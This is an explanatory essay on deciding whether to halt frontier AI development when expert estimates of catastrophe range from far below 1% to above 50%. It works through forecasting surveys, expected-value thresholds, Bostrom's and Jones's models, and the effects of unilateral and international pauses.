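# Deciding whether to halt AI when expert estimates of catastrophe differ by orders of magnitude

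## The decision to halt and the spread of expert estimates

Expert estimates of the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a global catastrophe range from far below 1% to above 50%. Governments and AI companies have the power to halt AI development, but they have little reason to use it if they believe the low estimates. If they believe the high ones, they have little reason to wait. A decision-maker who cannot tell which experts are right might average the estimates, defer to some of the experts, or take the disagreement as a sign that the evidence supports no single probability.

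A halt here means an enforced stop, temporary or indefinite, to training or deploying the most capable AI systems. Training is the long computation that produces an AI model, and deployment makes the finished model available to users. A catastrophe is an event that kills more than 10% of people within five years, which today means more than 800 million deaths. Some forecasters define catastrophe differently, which can change their estimates enormously.

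### Who can halt AI, and what a mistake would cost

On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive suspending access by any foreign national to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models from the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic withdrew both models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the directive came two days after the close of a survey that asked, among other things, when a major government would restrict an AI release. The models returned on July 1, according to an October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, so the halt to deployment lasted less than three weeks.

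The second event was a delay in training that no government ordered. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining (the first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment (making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend) and that no incident had prompted it. The delay is only loosely a halt, because nobody enforces it on Anthropic and it does not bind competitors.

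Both measures were small compared with an indefinite halt to the whole industry, but larger ones are plausible. In the institute's survey, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June order did not count because the two models had already been released. Forecasters who expected an early restriction cited powers under the EU's AI Act that took effect in August 2026.

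If a government orders a long halt and AI would have turned out safe, people go without the benefits of the halted systems, and some die as a result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters thought rapid progress could prevent over a million deaths from diseases that medicine cannot now eradicate and raise life expectancy by ten years. A halt that binds only some developers has a further drawback, since the others carry on. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, describe the companies' dilemma as whether to slow down and fall behind or press on and lose control.

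If the government instead lets the work continue and the pessimists are right, hundreds of millions of people will die, possibly everyone, and no later decision can repair that. A government can lift a mistaken halt, though this does not help patients who died in the meantime. This asymmetry is a reason to take even fairly small probabilities of catastrophe seriously, but it does not settle how small a probability should still count. Not everyone is persuaded that a slowdown is wise. In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Ferguson (2026) called the sudden turn towards pausing a "nonrational decision" and thought the near-universal agreement on it was a bad sign.

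### Percentages, odds and orders of magnitude

A probability of 1% is one chance in a hundred, and 0.01% is one in ten thousand. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 0.1% and 10% differ by two orders of magnitude.

A probability can also be written as odds, which are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p). A probability of 20% gives odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, which a bookmaker would quote as four to one against. Small probabilities are nearly equal to their odds (1% is odds of 0.0101), but the two diverge as the probability rises, with 50% giving odds of 1, 90% giving 9, and 99% giving 99. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by eleven, as does going from 1% to 10%, although each step adds only nine percentage points. Some methods of combining forecasts work with odds for this reason.

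When experts disagree about the probability of catastrophe, the decision to halt depends on whether their estimates fall on the same side of a threshold, the probability above which halting has the better expected result. The threshold depends on what would be lost by halting and how much harm a halt would prevent. If it is 2%, experts who estimate 0.00001% and 1% give the same advice even though their estimates differ by a factor of 100,000, while experts who estimate 1.5% and 3% give opposite advice with estimates that differ by a factor of two. Neither the ratio between estimates nor the difference between them is quite the right measure for this decision, and the two can also conflict. Estimates of 0.01% and 0.1% differ by a factor of ten but only 0.09 percentage points, while estimates of 10% and 50% differ by a factor of five but 40 points.

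### What panels of forecasters expect

The most recent large body of forecasts comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year survey that tracks the forecasts of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere. The organisers chose these domain experts for their knowledge of AI, not for any forecasting record.

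In Wave 9, which ran from May 19 to June 10, 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe, using the 10% definition given above, under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave a catastrophe by 2100 a 2% chance after slow progress and a 10% chance after rapid progress. The relative gap was larger for a catastrophe by 2030, which got a 0.08% chance in the slow scenario and 1% in the rapid one, about twelve times as high. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is dangerous because it leaves policy and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about how far a disaster would go, since some expected smaller events to frighten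 governments into adopting protective rules before a tenth of humanity had died.

The experts also gave estimates without being told which scenario to assume, and their median was 5% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). The same publication introduced a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models. Their median for 2100 was 12.3%, and their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. By July 2026 an AI model had matched superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark of forecasting questions, which is some reason to consider the models' forecasts, although the benchmark cannot test a forecast for 2100.

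An older study, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, lets us compare superforecasters and experts on the same question. The institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Over four stages, they refined their own forecasts and discussed them in teams, and they could win prizes for well-argued written reasons. Participants couldn't wait until 2100 to be rewarded for accurate forecasts, so the organisers used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher for getting close. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, cautions that there is too little evidence to show that good reciprocal scores go with accuracy over decades.

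In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, and the median AI expert put it at 12%. For human extinction from AI by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000, the medians were 0.38% and 3%, a ratio of about eight. The two groups differed most, proportionally, on extinction by 2030, where the medians were 0.0001% and 0.02%, a ratio of 200.

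| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | Hadshar |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | Hadshar |
| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP experts, 2026, no scenario | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | Forecasting Research Institute |
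| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% | Forecasting Research Institute |

The 2022 and 2026 panels had different members and different incentives, and only 30 AI experts answered the question in 2022. The fall from 12% to 5% is therefore not good evidence that experts became less worried.

The tournament's superforecasters and experts remained divided after discussion. They disagreed more about AI than about any other risk, and few participants changed their minds, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A later project brought together 22 people from opposing camps, and one side's estimate was 20% while the other's was 0.12%, according to the institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. Events so far do not favor either group, since superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the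 38 near-term questions covered in the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

All these figures depend heavily on the 10% definition. The Wave 9 panel also forecast a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median expert gave that a 62% chance, compared with 2% for a catastrophe by the same date. The median superforecaster gave it 70%, so the superforecasters' low estimates in 2022 probably reflected doubt that serious harm would escalate to mass death, rather than general faith in AI.

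*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri et al., 2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts. According to MIT Sloan's summary, they thought 18 of 24 risks were more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes on current trajectories. The study counts an outcome as catastrophic if it causes at least a million deaths, $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable harm, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. These percentages are far higher than the 0.3% that LEAP's experts give for 2030, but much of the gap may come from a difference in the questions.

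### The spread behind the medians

A median doesn't measure how much experts disagree, because it would stay the same if everyone above it doubled their estimate. In LEAP's early waves, Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of all the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between experts.

The individual answers from the 2022 tournament are public. Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, all of whom had qualified by forecasting well, the highest answer was 100 billion times the lowest, a difference of eleven orders of magnitude. This ratio compares the two most extreme answers, so it exaggerates the typical gap. Still, at least a tenth of the superforecasters answered below 0.00002%, or one in five million, which is four orders of magnitude below the group's median of 0.38%.

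The AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction spanned roughly ten orders of magnitude for 2030. Their estimates for 2100 were much closer together, running fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty, apart from two very low answers.

The very smallest estimates may not mean much. Nobody has practice in telling a one-in-a-billion event from a one-in-a-trillion event, and the way a question is asked can change people's answers greatly. When the organisers asked members of the public for the total risk of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell to one in 30 million. Experts' answers may shift less, but a decision maker can still reasonably read "one in a billion" as "I think this is negligible" and ignore the exact number of zeros, particularly since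 any plausible threshold for a halt is far higher.

### Estimates from named individuals

Public debate relies mostly on estimates from well-known people. Such an estimate is usually called p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some speakers use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society.

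Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of the development of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) writes that what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome. That range applies to the decisions, and it is less clear when the deaths would occur. Irving says the figure is not precise. It reflects several basic debates about AI that remain open and that Irving believes will stay open until it is too late to change course. Irving therefore concludes that the time to pause development is now.

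Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the probability that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, in a post that VandeHei and Allen reported in September 2026. His estimate is much more pessimistic than the 10% that LEAP's median expert gives in the rapid scenario, because that figure is for the death of a tenth of humanity by 2100.

Estimates from other well-known AI researchers span nearly the whole scale. Scribner lists Roman Yampolskiy, who works on AI safety, at 99.99% and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, at 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun gives no number and says only that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Sources also report the same estimate differently. Scribner gives Amodei's as a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome, while the Forecasting Research Institute gives it as a 25% chance of human extinction, which is a far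 worse event.

These estimates may be unreliable. Hinton told an interviewer that anybody who offers such probabilities is making a wild guess. Critics cited by VandeHei and Allen accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. People who think the risk is negligible seldom publish a figure, so a list of famous estimates is probably biased upward.

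Surveys of researchers at least partly avoid the last problem. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, whose median probability for human extinction or a similarly bad outcome from advanced AI was 5%. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher can favour this policy with a p(doom) of 50% or 3%.

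### A panel of five experts

Real estimates differ in the event they describe, the period they cover and the date they were made, so it is hard to see the effect of a method for combining them. An invented panel avoids this problem because its five members all estimate the probability that AI causes a catastrophe over the same period if nobody orders a halt. The threshold for halting is 2%, chosen for illustration.

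| Expert | Background | Probability | As a chance | Odds | Advice at a 2% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Generalist forecaster | 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0001 | Continue |
| B | Generalist forecaster | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001 | Continue |
| C | Machine-learning researcher | 1% | 1 in 100 | 0.0101 | Continue |
| D | AI safety researcher | 10% | 1 in 10 | 0.111 | Halt |
| E | AI safety researcher | 50% | 1 in 2 | 1 | Halt |

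E's estimate is 5,000 times A's, a modest spread by the standards of the 2022 tournament. A and B are well below the median superforecaster's 2.13% for a catastrophe by 2100, so they represent the more sceptical superforecasters. D gives the same figure as LEAP's median expert in the rapid scenario, and E is about as worried as Irving.

Much of the disagreement on this panel doesn't affect the decision. A, B and C's estimates span two orders of magnitude, but all three would advise the government to continue. D and E would both advise a halt, despite their own differences. The disagreement between C and D matters because the threshold for a halt lies between their estimates. On a simple vote, the panel favors continuing, three to two. If the threshold dropped to 0.5%, perhaps because a halt turned out to be cheaper than anyone thought, C would change sides and the panel would vote three to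 two for a halt, without any expert revising an estimate.

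## What probability of catastrophe would justify a halt

The panel's 2% threshold comes from a simple calculation. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe without a halt, and let L be the loss if it happens. Let c be the loss from halting, which people bear whether or not AI would have been dangerous, and let e be the share of the risk that the halt removes. L and c must be in the same unit, such as dollars, deaths or years of life.

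If the government lets the work continue, the expected loss is p × L. If it orders a halt, people bear the cost c for certain, and the risk that remains adds an expected loss of (1 − e) × p × L. Halting is therefore better when

p × e × L > c, or equivalently p > c/(eL).

Suppose that a halt would do 1% as much harm as a catastrophe and remove half the risk. A halt is then justified if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 0.01/0.5, or 2%. This assumes a very harmful halt, as bad as 8 million deaths if the catastrophe would kill 800 million people.

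Only disagreement across the threshold affects the decision, so a government should try to find out whether C (1%) or D (10%) is right, rather than A or B. The possible mistakes also differ in size, which a simple vote of the panel doesn't reflect. If A is right that the probability is 0.01%, a halt wastes almost 1% of L. If E is right that it is 50%, letting the work continue loses 24% of L in expectation, because a halt would have saved 25% and lost 1%.

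The table shows that the threshold varies a great deal with c and e. The panel members who would favor a halt are in brackets.

| Cost of the halt | Halt removes 90% of the risk | Halt removes 50% | Halt removes 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of L | 0.11% (C, D, E) | 0.2% (C, D, E) | 2% (D, E) |
| 1% of L | 1.1% (D, E) | 2% (D, E) | 20% (E) |
| 10% of L | 11% (E) | 20% (E) | 200% (nobody) |

A threshold of 200% means that even a certain catastrophe would not justify the halt. The other thresholds span more than two orders of magnitude, so two officials who agree on p can still give opposite advice. The formula also assumes a single p to compare with the threshold, which rules that use a range of probabilities do not require.

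### A price for the risk of death

One way to estimate L is to use the value that governments put on a life. US agencies use about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies this figure to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of US output per person (about $85,000). If the danger will arrive once in the next 10 to 20 years, people can spread the spending over that time, and Jones suggests that 5% to 10% of income a year could be appropriate, before adjusting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

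In Jones's baseline case, the risk of extinction is 1%. Spending on safety can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety each year for a decade. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%. Some scenarios justify no spending, mainly those in which the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. For comparison, the US gave up nearly 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a Covid-19 mortality risk of about 0.3%, although Jones doubts that this was the right amount.

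Jones estimates how much to spend on making AI safer if development continues, not what a halt is worth, but the same value of life gives a threshold for a halt. If a catastrophe kills everyone, L is $10 million per person, and the 2% threshold applies to a halt that costs each American $100,000 and removes half the risk. If the halt removed as much risk but cost only a tenth of a year's output, or $8,500 each, the threshold would be 0.17%, and C would join D and E in favoring it. If the catastrophe killed only a tenth of the population, L would be ten times smaller and that threshold would rise to 1.7%. The definition of catastrophe therefore affects the threshold as well as the estimates of catastrophe's probability.

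The $10 million figure is easier to defend for a 1% risk of death than for a 50% risk. Economists infer it from how people trade money against small risks, and hardly anyone could pay the $5 million it implies for eliminating a 50% risk.

The larger gap is in the cost of a halt, which would also postpone any health benefits from AI. $8,500 may be far too little to cover those. In an earlier paper that Jones cites, he found that fairly large risks of extinction were worth taking if AI also reduced ordinary mortality.

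### Launching now or never

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people alive today and asks what would maximise their remaining years of life. Without superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), they have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom supposes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, around 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

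If launching superintelligence immediately has a probability x of killing everyone, it is better than never launching when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. All five panel members, including E, would tell the government to continue.

This is the same formula with different inputs. A permanent ban removes all of the risk, so e is 1. A catastrophe destroys 1,400 years of expected life per person, so L is 1,400, and a ban gives up 1,360 of those years, so c is 1,360. Dividing c by L gives 97%. Bostrom's answer is so different from Jones's because in Bostrom's model a ban gives up nearly as many years of life as a catastrophe destroys. Both leave future generations out of their main calculations.

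The limit is so high mainly because Bostrom assumes a successful launch would give people 1,400 more years. If it gave them 60 years instead of the 40 they would otherwise have, perhaps because nobody found a way to stop ageing, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life is now, the limit would rise to 67%. Even 33% is far above most forecasters' estimates, so someone who accepts Bostrom's framing doesn't need to believe in thousand-year lives to reject a permanent ban.

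### Waiting for a safer launch

Most people who want a halt want time for safety research rather than a permanent ban on AI, and Bostrom's other models allow for this. In these models, 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes each year while the world waits, which corresponds to a remaining life expectancy of 40 years, and safety work reduces the risk from launching AI by some fraction each year.

Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, m₀ and m₁ the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and r the continuous rate at which the risk declines. Bostrom's solution for the best launch date implies that some delay is worthwhile if

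p₀ > (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

and that the delay should end when the risk has fallen to that level. The reasoning is that another month of waiting costs lives at a steady rate, while the safety gained each month shrinks as the remaining risk shrinks.

The right-hand side is 3.4% if safety work halves the risk every year, 19% if it cuts the risk by 10% a year, and 69% if it cuts the risk by only 1% a year. The best delays for three of the panel's estimates, treated here as probabilities that everyone dies, are as follows.

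| Risk of launching today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (C) | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% (D) | No delay | No delay | 1.6 years |
| 50% (E) | No delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |

A temporary halt can be worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe is under 4%, even assuming the same 1,400-year lifespans that made a permanent ban unattractive below 97%. The 97% threshold applies to a permanent ban, which few governments will have to decide on. The speed of safety research matters more in the timing model, and experts disagree about that too. Waiting is pointless if progress is very slow, and the wait can be short if progress is very fast.

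In Bostrom's basic model, the best delay is longer if people care less about the distant future or value the thousandth year of life less than the fiftieth. It is generally shorter if life after the launch would be better. In the more elaborate versions, safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study, so the best plan is often to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. On this view, halting training now would be too early, though halting deployment later might not be. Bostrom warns that no particular policy follows from the models alone, because nobody fully controls the timing and a badly designed pause could do harm.

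### Objections to counting years of life

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the position of Bostrom's paper accelerationist and criticizes its focus on people alive today. Bostrom acknowledges this restriction and promises to include future people in a later analysis. Häggström still objects because a paper that leaves out most of what is at stake can influence policy before that analysis appears.

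He also thinks the model misrepresents what living people want. He suspects that if most people were asked how much risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, they would think the question was mad rather than name 95%, 20% or even 1%. This is a guess about public opinion, and Bostrom does model people who value each extra year less than the last, which lengthens the best delays but doesn't change the general pattern. Still, the guess is plausible, because many people care about their children and about humanity continuing, which a count of their own remaining years leaves out.

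Häggström also objects that Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent. He would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anybody launched superintelligence. This objection doesn't depend on the value of p, because it concerns who may impose the risk. A halt would also have trouble meeting this standard. If Bostrom is right about the medical benefits, a long halt would deny many people who are now old or ill treatment that could save them, and they haven't agreed to that either.

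In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace of AI Impacts disputes that c is large. She thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are "minuscule" compared with those of regulating it too little. She also sees little risk that a society that stopped AI would fail to restart it for an extremely long time, because people will probably not forget about the technology if it is so valuable.

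Bostrom is more worried that a halt would become permanent. He suggests that the people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so they may prefer to keep waiting, and so may their successors. This disagreement can easily change the decision. On Bostrom's assumptions, a one-year halt causes a loss of about 2.4% of L, because some people die before the launch, while a permanent halt causes a loss of 97%. A 5% chance that the one-year halt becomes permanent would raise its expected loss to about 7% of L. If the halt removes half the risk, the threshold then rises from about 5% to about 14%, and D no longer supports a halt.

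Grace seems right about a halt by one company or one country, since competitors would press it to resume. Bostrom concedes that such pressure would probably prevent endless delay. The danger of endless delay is greater if a single international body controls all development. Grace's claim about the relative stakes also depends on how much would be lost in a temporary halt. She may be right that this loss is small next to extinction, but at D's or C's probability, even a loss of a few percent of L matters.

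### Counting future generations

A catastrophe that kills everyone also prevents future generations from existing. Someone who counts this as a loss should use a much larger L, which lowers the threshold proportionally. Suppose extinction is 1,000 times worse once future generations count, and the cost of the halt stays the same. The threshold then drops from 2% to 0.002%, and even A, whose estimate is 0.01%, would have to recommend a halt.

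There are two reasons for caution about that result. First, the larger L applies only to extinction or permanent collapse, while the panel's estimates cover any event that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Most of those events might leave survivors who could rebuild. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought AI was about a sixth as likely to cause extinction as to cause a catastrophe. Second, c can also grow. A delay of a few years harms future generations very little, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be worthwhile from this perspective if they reduce the risk of extinction. But a permanent ban could deprive future people of whatever good AI would have done, so concern for them does not clearly support every kind of halt.

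In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that democratic governments should not set policy as though it would be a great moral loss if future people never existed. Many voters do not think it would be, and they would reasonably refuse the extreme sacrifices that such a policy would impose on the present generation for tiny reductions in risk.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley recommend the cost-benefit analysis that governments already use, which counts the deaths of existing people. They argue that this alone justifies spending much more on prevention, using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century, which are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. Combined, these imply a risk of at least 17% per century, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley define a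 global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion of the world's roughly 9 billion people, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

At Jones's $10 million per life, removing that whole risk would be worth $100,000 to each American, even without counting future generations. A halt may not pass the same test, because AI accounts for only part of the 1%, and stopping an industry would cost far more than the interventions Shulman and Thornley describe against pandemics, such as prototype vaccines and protective equipment. Their argument does mean that a government can take a 1% probability seriously without first settling the ethics of future people. If citizens care about later generations and are willing to pay to protect them, the government can add that amount to L.

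### How much of the risk a halt removes

The value of e depends on what would happen without the halt and what happens after it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers and governments behave, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. If mandatory testing or better security could remove a third of the risk cheaply, a government should do that first and count only any further reduction as a benefit of the halt.

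A halt reduces the danger only if something improves in the meantime, such as safety research, security or the rules. A halt can also delay dangerous AI by less than its own length. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run by at least six weeks. The group's model puts the delay to dangerous capabilities at a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic did not stop its other research and development, so most progress towards the next systems could continue.

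Delaying the use of new models inside the companies seems to have more effect. Anthropic has said it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for the industry. Lifland estimates that the longer wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the latest takeoff model from Lifland's group and finds that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. During the wait, researchers would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

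These figures measure time gained rather than e, the share of risk removed. If Anthropic used its six weeks to make its model much harder to steal, the delay might have removed more risk than two or three days would suggest. The delay also cost far less than an industry-wide halt, and the threshold stays the same if c and e shrink in proportion. For example, a halt that costs 0.01% of L and removes 0.5% of the risk has a threshold of 2%, the same as the panel's.

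Rivals complicate the decision further. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. If both race, the probability of catastrophe is 80%. A 12-month pause by both, with safety research continuing, lowers it to 27% (e = 66%), and a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29% (e = 64%). These probabilities are high because the model starts from 75% for development at full speed, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan uses that figure as an illustration, not an estimate of the real risk, so the results are useful for comparing policies but not as forecasts.

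The unilateral pause does surprisingly well because the follower initially gets about 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower slows down as it catches up, so the leader can pause for 12 months before being overtaken. Real leads may be shorter. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A single company can therefore pause for much less time than Gan's leading country without losing its lead.

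A mutual pause can last longer, but its estimated value depends heavily on whether the first country to finish developing the most advanced AI can end the danger from both programs. If it can, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the probability of catastrophe to 7%, for an e of 91%. If the other country's program stays dangerous until it finishes too, the probability is 79%. That figure can't be compared with the 80% for a race to judge the pause's effect, because the 80% assumes that the first arrival ends the danger. An agreement may also not last two years. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, which makes secret cheating faster, and in Gan's main example the two countries can sustain cooperation for only 18.9 months unless monitoring gets cheaper or they share commitments to safety research.

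Some rules have a negative e, so no estimate of p, however high, would justify them as a way to reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the same model, a monthly limit on risk that binds only the leader lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the overall chance of one, because it slows the leader late in development and lets the follower catch up when both have very capable systems.

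A pause can also be conditional. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which one company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes training if the others don't follow. This limits c, since a failed attempt is short, and e could be much larger if competitors join. The main thing to estimate is then how likely they are to join, and the experts' probabilities of catastrophe help little with that.

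Lifland doubts that short pauses could make the risk very small. He thinks that would take many years of slower development, longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Such an agreement could remove far more of the risk than a company's pause, but Bostrom thinks this kind of halt is the most likely to become permanent, so both e and c would be large.

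## Why the estimates differ so much

Experts sometimes give different probabilities because they answered different questions, or the same question in a different form. Careful wording can remove much of that difference. The rest is harder to remove because experts also disagree about which kinds of evidence to trust.

### Differences in the question

In April and May 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 "sceptics", who thought an AI catastrophe unlikely, and a "concerned" group of 11 who were much more worried (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years. The sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%, about 170 times higher,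 but the ratio was much smaller on broader questions.

| What AI causes | Sceptics | Concerned group | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | 20 |
| Death of over 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | 31 |
| Severe harm by 2100 | 7.6% | 35% | 4.6 | 27 |
| Severe harm within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% | 1.3 | 10 |

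Severe harm covers extinction, the loss of half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10. The sceptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, which explains why they were less doubtful about the death of 60% of people than about extinction. But the gap between the two groups, in percentage points, was larger on the 60% question, so they disagree about more than whether a few people would survive.

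With a threshold of 2%, the groups give opposite advice on the first two rows, and both groups' estimates are above the threshold on the third. They might still disagree about a halt there. A fall in well-being is a smaller loss than the death of most of humanity, so the threshold for preventing it should be higher.

Much of the disagreement is about dates. The median sceptic gave severe harm a 12% chance between 2100 and 2200 and a 20% chance between 2200 and 3000. The concerned group's medians were 3% and 1%. (Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.) Both groups gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work. Yet the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics argued that some important tasks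 would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy the most powerful systems. If they are right about the dates, halting AI for a few years now would remove little of the risk, even though the risk over a thousand years is large.

Estimates also depend on assumptions about how fast AI will progress, as the gap between LEAP's slow and rapid scenarios showed. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates of extinction by 2100 when asked to suppose that human-level or economically transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

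Most forecasters estimate the probability of catastrophe all things considered, including whatever governments do, but the threshold formula needs the probability if nobody orders a halt. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the 2023 project, and three of them said that governments and the public were taking the risk more seriously. One went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. Several sceptics likewise expected people to notice the danger and respond. If a government does nothing because an estimate is low, it may be relying on a forecaster who assumed that it would act.

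Rosenberg and colleagues also asked participants to suppose that an enforced international agreement had stopped AI capabilities research for at least six months by 2030. The median concerned participant would then put the risk of catastrophe at 9%, compared with about 22% without such a pause. The median sceptic would put it at 0.09% instead of 0.10%. These reductions of 59% and 10% probably don't measure the effect of the pause itself, because a world that can agree on a pause is likely to be safer in other ways, and participants spent only about ten minutes on the question. Still, the answers suggest that experts disagree about how much a halt would help as well as about how likely a catastrophe is.

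### Percentages, odds and time to think

The public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers of the 2022 tournament asked for odds instead of percentages, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's report. The odds question asked people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" and gave ten examples for comparison, from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

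The organisers changed two things at once, so we don't know which had the larger effect. Readers discussing the result suggested that people given a percentage scale tend to choose numbers between 1 and 99, that the examples led people to give lower answers, or that people associate odds with lotteries and other remote chances. Whichever explanation is right, we can't learn much about what the public believes from either 5% or 1 in 15 million.

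Such effects may also influence experts. The background material for the tournament listed seven earlier forecasts of the risk from AI. Four of them were exactly 5%, which could have drawn some participants towards that figure.

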